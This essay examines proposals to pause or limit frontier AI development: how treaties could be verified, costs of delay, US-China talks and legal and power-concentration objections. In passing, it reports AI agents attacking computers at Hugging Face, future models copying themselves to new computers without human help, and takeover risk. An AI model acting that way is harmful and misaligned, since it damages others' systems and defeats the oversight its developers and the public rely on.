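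The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were restrained is profit. Four technology companies planned to spend roughly $650 billion in 2026, more than 20,000 times what Preventive raised. Maas notes that states found it easier to abandon projects that took many years and had nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies earn money from each new model. Private investors also pay for most frontier AI, so a government can't stop it by withholding grants, as NIH could with recombinant DNA. Control over chips might give governments similar power, but they would have to use it against some of their most valuable companies.

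Today's models and narrower software could substitute for more capable ones in many civilian uses. But a government that fears falling behind a rival has no obvious substitute for the most capable model, whereas the US still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones.

Sceptics can fairly say that no technology this profitable and this useful to rival states has been stopped for long. Supporters of limits can reply that many people also thought earlier restraint was impossible, and that even a pause of a few months gave biologists time to write rules. The cases show that technology can sometimes be stopped, but they support a short pause with a clear purpose better than a permanent ban.

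The amount of restraint needed also depends on how much harm a single violation could do. Three gene-edited children were born despite the rules, and the international ban stayed in place. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could do irreversible damage, a ban that almost everyone obeyed might still fail to prevent it.

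## Could limits on development be verified, and would they last?

A government that halts its own AI developers risks falling behind a rival that continues in secret, so it will want evidence that other countries have stopped too. For a limit on training, most of that evidence would have to come from chips and the people who use them.

### What inspectors would need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to check an AI agreement. In its scenario, a country declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then have four tasks: check that each model came from the training the country reported, check that the model obeys the rules, account for all the computing time in the declared data centres, and search for undeclared ones. A country that wants to cheat will do so where the checking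 is weakest, so doing three of these tasks well wouldn't make up for neglecting the fourth.

These methods are for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the speed assumed throughout, 2,000 chips would do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. That is six times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Under a treaty that strict, inspectors would have to check much smaller clusters.

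Even perfect inspections would show only that a developer kept to the limit. Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish that a model trained below the limit is safe.

### Finding the chips

Counting new chips is the easiest part of verification because so few factories make them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Tracking could become harder if more countries make their own chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

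Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones, which leave few records. The central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to show inspectors the chips at military sites, and that countries expecting a ban may stockpile chips.

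Inspection would be much easier if owners moved their chips into a small number of registered data centres. Barnett suggests preparing for this now by selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them access through cloud companies instead. Future chips could also be designed to verify their location and stop working if verification fails. But in 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated this technology not ready, and inspectors would still have to find older chips without it by other means.

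Governments could avoid some of these problems by halting chip production altogether. Rival countries could check fairly easily that a factory had shut, using satellite images and records of electricity use. But a halt would leave all existing chips running, so it would achieve less the later it began.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors who have found a data centre still don't know what its chips are doing. Most proposed agreements would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from forbidden training. As a last resort, a country could switch its chips off and let rivals check, which would be simple, but people would also lose the use of today's AI.

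Baker and colleagues describe several technical ways to verify limits while the chips keep running. Security features inside a chip could record what it does, for inspectors to analyse later. This would give inspectors the most complete view, but they would have to trust the chip's design and manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips.

Alternatively, inspectors could attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the data passing through with the work the developer had declared. Engineers could add such devices to existing data centres, and both sides could examine them beforehand. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from this data that a cluster did only what its owner declared.

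Inspectors could also combine power meters with spot checks. They would estimate how much computing a site had done from the electricity it used, then repeat parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. If a developer had falsified 5% of the records of a long training run, inspectors who repeated 60 randomly chosen parts would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one with false records. They would still have to recognise the records as false, and researchers need better tests for records designed to deceive inspectors.

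Power readings also have a margin of error. If inspectors can estimate a site's computing only to within 5%, they could miss the work of about 5,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Those chips could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Power readings would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

All these methods must also protect secrets, since no company or country will accept inspections that expose its model weights. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect countries could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Barnett wrote in 2026 that the existing work still needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

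### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and install tamper-resistant cameras. They can also interview engineers separately and look for contradictions. Governments can protect and reward employees who report violations, and can continue to spy on each other.

Whether insiders will report a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%. The real chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them all. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect before a leading scientist defected.

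The table shows the readiness grades that Barnett and colleagues assigned in July 2025. "High" means the method faces no technological hurdles, "medium" means it needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Smuggled chips leave few records |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High | Governments may close military sites |
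| Whistleblower programmes | High | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Medium | Many owners would have to cooperate |
| Chips that prove their location | Low | Older chips lack the feature |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low | Both sides must trust the hardware |
| Software that monitors what chips do | Low | Owners could interfere with it |

These grades cover only the technology, not whether the US or Chinese government would accept it. Barnett and colleagues also give a high grade to controlling whole data centres, a category that ranges from switching chips off to identifying from outside what they are computing. But Baker and colleagues treat identifying chips' work from outside as an unsolved problem.

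A government could also use inspection systems to steal secrets or gain control over other people's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest watching only very large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any action against a violator. Inspectors can't punish or stop a violator by themselves, so someone else would still have to do it.

### Why a limit on training would weaken

An agreement that worked in its first year could fail a few years later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett sorts the likely causes of failure by how easily governments could reverse them. A government that refuses inspections can later allow them. Collecting chips that have spread across many countries would be difficult, and making people forget a better training method would be almost impossible.

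One possible cause is training spread over many sites. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data, so developers put them close together. Splitting a run between distant sites is still slow and difficult, but leading companies and smaller groups are publishing methods that need less communication. If these methods became good enough, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters, or governments would have to limit the memory of unmonitored ones. Either change would affect many more universities and businesses.

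A limit on training also wouldn't restrict the ability reasoning models gain by running longer. The hardest case is a dangerous model that already exists. Because its owner can't prove that every copy is gone, other countries would want to monitor any cluster able to run it. Future models might also copy themselves to new computers without human help. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, but admits that nobody can predict which training run will produce it.

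### How fast would the threshold go out of date?

Algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, would wear down a training limit even if nobody cheated. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

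The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| | 3 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed after one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute needed after two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | About 4 years | About 13 months |
| Time 16 H100s would take after two years | About 55 years | About 7 weeks |

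The last row uses 16 H100s because the draft agreement would let people keep that many without registering them. At the low rate, an unregistered cluster of that size would still be no threat after two years, but at the high rate, its owner could train today's most advanced kind of model in less than two months.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. To keep pace for two years, they would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ at the low rate, or to 2.8 × 10²⁰ at the high rate. A single H100 could reach the lower limit in eight days, so inspectors would then have to control individual chips, and perhaps eventually home computers.

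Such a wide range makes it hard to plan a treaty. A halt might also slow progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that can do research themselves might speed it up. The low estimate supports an agreement that governments revise every year or so, while the high one suggests that a compute limit alone would soon be useless.

### Restricting research

Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months. The restrictions would resemble those in the draft agreement, and research on narrower systems, such as software that reads X-rays, could continue.

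To enforce limits on AI research, governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks this might be feasible because few people can currently advance the most capable models, and others would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Other options Barnett and colleagues list are monitoring researchers' computers and instructing AI models not to help with forbidden research.

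These are much greater intrusions than counting chips. Governments might use a list of AI researchers to watch critics or stop people from emigrating. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development, but expect governments to need even more invasive ones if they wait until dangerous systems exist.

Restrictions on human researchers would also become much less effective once AI could do the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models were working on, which is one reason Barnett treats automated AI research as a danger in itself.

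### Will cheap models catch up anyway?

Even without a limit on the largest training runs, developers with little money may get close to the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this prediction on a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

prediction error = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used. Using ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the error above 1.7. This lowers the error by about 0.26 when starting from 10²⁰ FLOP, but by only 0.03 when starting from 10²⁶.

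Gundlach and colleagues compare a company that increases its spending about 3.6 times a year with a developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods, which make each dollar go almost four times as far every year. On these figures, if the two start out equal, the company's lead, measured as the difference in error, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten.

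The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that were cheap to use had come close to the best ones on a test of general knowledge. But when they compared models by size, which is a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed to be holding steady or even growing.

Their formula also describes how well models learn to imitate human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on material written by other models, which can teach them skills that people don't have. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their prediction holds for such training. They also note that small differences could matter a lot when systems compete, as when an attacker's model needs to find only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

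If they are right, a cap on large training runs would only delay dangerous abilities, because permitted models would gradually approach the abilities of banned ones. Governments would then have to slow the research that helps everyone, as Barnett proposes, or prepare for these abilities to spread, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. But if extra compute brings such small gains, the largest training runs may also be less dangerous than supporters of a cap fear.

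### Could governments monitor inference instead?

*Beyond Training* examines how governments could control the running of models, since current compute thresholds don't cover it. In its example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that can reason for longer or try many answers. The second model would be at the draft agreement's maximum.

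*Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference rely on technology already in commercial use. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. None is adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although a cloud company's own controls may remain. Most of these ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

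Inference controls could help a country enforce its own laws on companies, but they are a poor basis for a treaty between rival countries. Controls that monitor individual requests also threaten users' privacy.

### What the US and China have agreed

American and Soviet leaders accepted inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues likewise note that rivals cooperated quickly after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

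The US and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In May 2026 they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he urged safeguards and human control, while President Trump resisted curbs. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

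CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel could be very useful if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, the way OpenAI's agents attacked computers at Hugging Face. But it depends on each government choosing to report, so it would not reveal a training run that a government was hiding.

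After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is a limit on use, so both countries could keep training more capable military models. It would also be hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launched can't tell whether an officer or a computer chose the target. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed superintelligence, without going into a definition.

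That same week, the US tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Baker and colleagues see a possible bargain. If American officials could reliably check how China used its chips, they might replace some broad bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. The bargain would need verification technology that neither country has yet.

### Britain's plan for the G20

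In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good rather than harm.

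Independent checks, the closest the plan comes to verification, could show whether a company had tested its models and followed its own safety rules, but not whether a country was training a model in secret. Burnham's aims also don't include any limit on training, so inspectors would have none to enforce.

Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even if an inspector confirmed that a developer had used the best available methods, people could still lose control of the model.

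The institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the mid-December G20 meeting in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet. Barnett suggests governments begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. This exchange would give inspectors a first list of sites to check, and Britain could propose it without asking anyone to stop training.

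## What would limits on development cost, and who would gain power?

Even a limit that inspectors could verify would delay some of AI's benefits, and someone would need the power to enforce it. Opponents of strict limits also warn that the limits would help China, restrict free speech and lead to a dangerous jump in capability when lifted.

### Delayed cures

In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, published the week after the 2023 open letter, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole argued on medical grounds against a pause. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had told them about AI that could detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. They wrote that a pause might mean "delaying and foregoing these advances".

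This objection is stronger now than it was in 2023. In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so better systems might speed up medical research too. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a new drug needs years of trials in people. But if a pause delays the drug's discovery by a year, patients still get it a year later. The pause would delay treatment by less only if there were already more promising drugs than hospitals and regulators could test.

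The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, each year of delay would result in about 620,000 more deaths.

Supporters of limits reply that most medical AI would remain legal. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for "Tool AI", meaning systems that stay under human control because they are narrow, limited in ability or unable to act alone. Doctors and biologists could use these tools to speed up their research. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". The dispute is therefore about how much of the benefit requires the systems that a limit would forbid, which nobody has measured.

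Limits would also have financial costs. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes that a pause would at first cut spending on AI training by 90%. Some of the chips left idle could run existing models for customers.

Customers would lose more if companies used the chips for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts all its chips into safety research before it resumes development. If this research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months would be enough to meet a limit on monthly risk, and customers would lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years. If the research is only about 70% as productive, they would lose 13%, including all the value from the first two years. If it is only half as productive, no plan could meet the limit without delaying AI by more than a year. These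 modeled results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

### When is a delay worthwhile?

A simple test compares what a delay protects with what it costs. A delay of *T* years is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × value at stake > *T* × yearly benefit forgone

Suppose a five-year pause loses 0.1% of the total value at stake each year, or 0.5% in total. To be worthwhile, the pause must reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.5%.

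People who accept this test can still reach different answers because they disagree about what to count. The table shows how much the result changes with that choice.

| What counts | Cost of one year's delay | Fall in risk needed to justify five years |
|---|---|---|
| All future generations, if humanity could last a million years | 0.0001% of the value | 0.0005 percentage points |
| The example above | 0.1% | 0.5 percentage points |
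| Only people alive today, if AI would end ageing | About 2.5% | About 12.5 percentage points |

The last row uses Bostrom's assumption that the average person has 40 years left to live, so roughly one person in 40 would die during each year of delay and miss a much longer life. If AI brought better software and somewhat better medicine instead of an end to ageing, each year of delay would do far less harm.

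The fall in risk is just as uncertain. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives an example in which regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. Even a tenth of that fall, about 3.5 points, would justify a year's delay on any row of the table. But someone who puts the original risk at 1% can expect a pause to reduce it by at most one point, which would justify no more than five months' delay on the last row.

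The fall in risk must also be net of any risks that a pause creates or prolongs. A pause gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it could also, for example, allow a less careful developer to take the lead. People would also remain exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, such as pandemics.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so some of them were surprised when he argued for accepting high risks in his 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If success would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, building it at once increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33%.

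Waiting can be better than either building at once or never building, because safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay:

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

*p* is the chance of catastrophe today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to several cases.

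| Chance of catastrophe today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, people die during the wait for little added safety.

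Bostrom also favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects the first months of a pause at that stage to be the most productive, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. This advice works only if developers can keep the finished system under control while they study it. The Hugging Face attack, in which an unreleased model did most of the damage, is a reason to doubt that they can.

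The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but Haggstrom fears that policymakers will use the results anyway. Haggstrom points out that most people would not accept even a small chance of human extinction in exchange for a very long life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

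Another problem is that Bostrom's calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Many people would consider the first much worse because it would probably end humanity, though they would find the second monstrous too. The calculation is still useful against the assumption that delay does no harm, but it is a poor guide to how much risk a few companies should be allowed to impose on everyone else.

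The people who decide may also accept more risk than the public would. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

If the US slowed its developers and China did not, an authoritarian government might be the first to control the most powerful AI. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole compared this to the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a large advantage in computing power and should not give it away.

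The US lead over China in AI is short. In April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind American ones, and that a shortage of chips and money was holding Chinese companies back. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months. A five-year American pause would therefore use up the lead many times over if China kept developing AI.

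Catching up with a developer that has stopped takes longer than the lead suggests, because followers learn from leaders. They train on the leader's answers, read its research and sometimes steal its methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a follower six months behind that gets about 81% of its early progress this way. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, and it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The AI Futures Project uses the same point to argue for American rules, since slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with less to copy.

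On these figures, the US could accept a delay of a few months, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed, but not a unilateral pause of several years. Some slowdowns could increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The cap slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful rival time to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

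For this reason, most supporters of a long pause want China to join. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project was calling on the two countries to pause frontier research together temporarily. Both would avoid some risk without either gaining on the other. Aguirre adds that winning a race to superintelligence would be no victory if the winner couldn't control it. His argument is strong if loss of control is likely, but weaker if a rival could build powerful AI and keep it obedient.

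A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain over time if both countries go on collecting chips, as they may. A country that cheated in the third year could then reach the frozen frontier much faster than one that cheated in the first. Gan calculates that after two years of a pause, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to less than six. Inspectors would then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, but if the cost doubled, they would not start the pause.

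These numbers come from assumed values, but the underlying problem is real. The AI Futures Project wants the pause to last five years, which would require much cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips or greater trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US use its talks with China to start preparing ways to verify an agreement. The US has rejected centralised international control of AI, but it could prepare for verification without committing to a pause.

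### Who would control the permitted models?

Limits on development could leave a few organisations with far more power than everyone else. Howard argues that a company that has a model's weights can use the model for anything, while its customers can use it only in ways the company allows. If the model becomes essential for business, research and war, nobody without the weights can compete.

Licensing could make this gap permanent, because a newcomer would need official permission to build a model as good as the leaders'. Howard warns that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, and that people who want power would try to join it or the licensed companies. When an industry gains control over its regulator, economists call it regulatory capture.

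The companies' own calls for regulation have increased this suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 27 September, reported that experts thought the two companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. The companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might help. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons.

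Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement, but a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

The danger of regulatory capture depends on the kind of limit. A licence with expensive tests tends to protect companies that already have one. A cap on the size of training runs does more to restrain the leaders, because smaller rivals can keep growing until they reach the cap. But it also stops those rivals from overtaking the leaders, so a permanent cap could preserve the existing group of large developers.

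A limit could also let politicians punish companies they dislike. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could abuse a system in which assessors judge each company's risk. It considers a limit on computing power safer in this respect, because the same limit would apply to every company. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. If developers needed licences, the government could also put pressure on others by delaying them.

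### Would a ban give governments too much power?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would not lead to totalitarianism. The treaty they propose would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so it would not transfer a private monopoly to the state.

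Inspectors could enforce a ban on very large training runs by watching large data centres and leaving ordinary people alone. The claim that ordinary people would be left alone is less convincing for a ban that lasts many years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if chips and methods kept improving, people might be able to do important AI development on a laptop in ten years. To stop those improvements, they would limit what chip companies may design and what scientists may study.

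Bostrom also worries that a pause might exempt national security, which would move the most advanced work into the military, where the public could see less of it. He worries too that a worldwide system strong enough to stop all secret development might be hard to remove later. Lawmakers could reduce the first danger by refusing the exemption, but governments with the most advanced military AI would be the least willing to agree.

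Unrestricted development can also concentrate power. Aguirre points out that powerful AI would give power to the company or government that controlled it, or to the AI itself if nobody did. Aguirre suggests publicly owned AI developers and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. These measures would spread the money more widely but might not spread control.

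### Free speech and research

In the US, some limits on development could violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine two kinds of limit: licences for training or releasing models, and laws that make some AI research secret. They support both but expect the secrecy laws to be much harder to defend in court.

A law that stops scientists from publishing their results is a prior restraint, meaning the government blocks speech before anyone hears it. American courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Suppose a university researcher finds a way to train models with 20% less computing power. The method might bring a dangerous model closer, but so might many other methods, and a court would probably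 not call the threat immediate.

Licences have a better chance in court because they regulate a product through a procedure with deadlines and a right to appeal. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, because weights mainly instruct a machine rather than communicate with people. A law against publishing dangerous weights would therefore be easier to defend than a law against publishing the paper that explains how to make them.

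The leading case on whether software is protected speech began in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and the US government treated it as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal court agreed with Bernstein that software could be protected speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Courts have since looked at how far a program communicates ideas and how far it simply does a job. Lawyers therefore can't be sure how judges would treat AI.

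Nuclear research is one American precedent for secret science. In February 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement and relied instead on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Szilard acted voluntarily, but after the war the Atomic Energy Act made much nuclear research secret by law.

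Mark and Scher see that law as a model for AI. The comparison has limits, because nuclear research had few uses outside weapons and power stations, whereas the same AI methods can improve translation and medical software. Thousands of AI researchers also work openly in many countries already. Secrecy could slow safety research too, since outsiders find problems by studying published methods.

Limits on chips raise fewer constitutional problems because hardware isn't speech. But as methods improve, a long halt would also require limits on research, which are the hardest to defend legally. A short limit on training runs would be much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Congress would still need to pass a new law to impose one, since Mark and Scher doubt that existing laws give any agency enough authority.

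### Would progress jump after a pause?

Chip factories would probably keep working during a pause, and researchers might keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and methods all at once. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have little time to study each new generation of models.

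The effect could be large if, as Gan assumes, computing power doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. In Gan's scenario, the most dangerous period of development, from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, takes 18 months without a pause. The same progress would take about 11 months after a one-year pause at the start of that period, and between six and seven months after a two-year pause. The one-year pause would therefore delay the final system by only about five months, and people would have less time to react along the way.

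History provides little evidence of such jumps. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one reasonable match, the land speed record. The record stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. It rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it, and then rose very quickly for two years.

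The essay suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and students move to other fields while it lasts. Demand for the main input may also fall, which would slow that input's improvement. This last reason is weaker for AI now than when the essay appeared in 2023, because companies would still need huge numbers of chips to run existing models. The other two apply mostly to long bans. After a one-year pause, the engineers and investors would probably still be in the field.

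AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether developers would catch up after a pause or merely resume at their old speed. Governments could slow any catch-up by lifting the limit in steps. In Gan's scenario, after a one-year pause, a company could repeat its original 18-month path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. A regulator could limit development to that share and let the company use its other chips for customers or safety research. If better methods were invented during the pause, the share would have to be smaller still. Governments could also slow the production of new chips so that fewer accumulate during the pause.

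Critics also warn that a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom notes that people may keep finding reasons to wait a little longer, especially if those in charge are healthy and comfortable. A fixed end date would prevent this, but it would make a sudden jump in AI development more likely when the pause ends, since every developer could prepare for the same day. A law could instead raise the limit on computing power on a published schedule and require a new vote to stop any increase.
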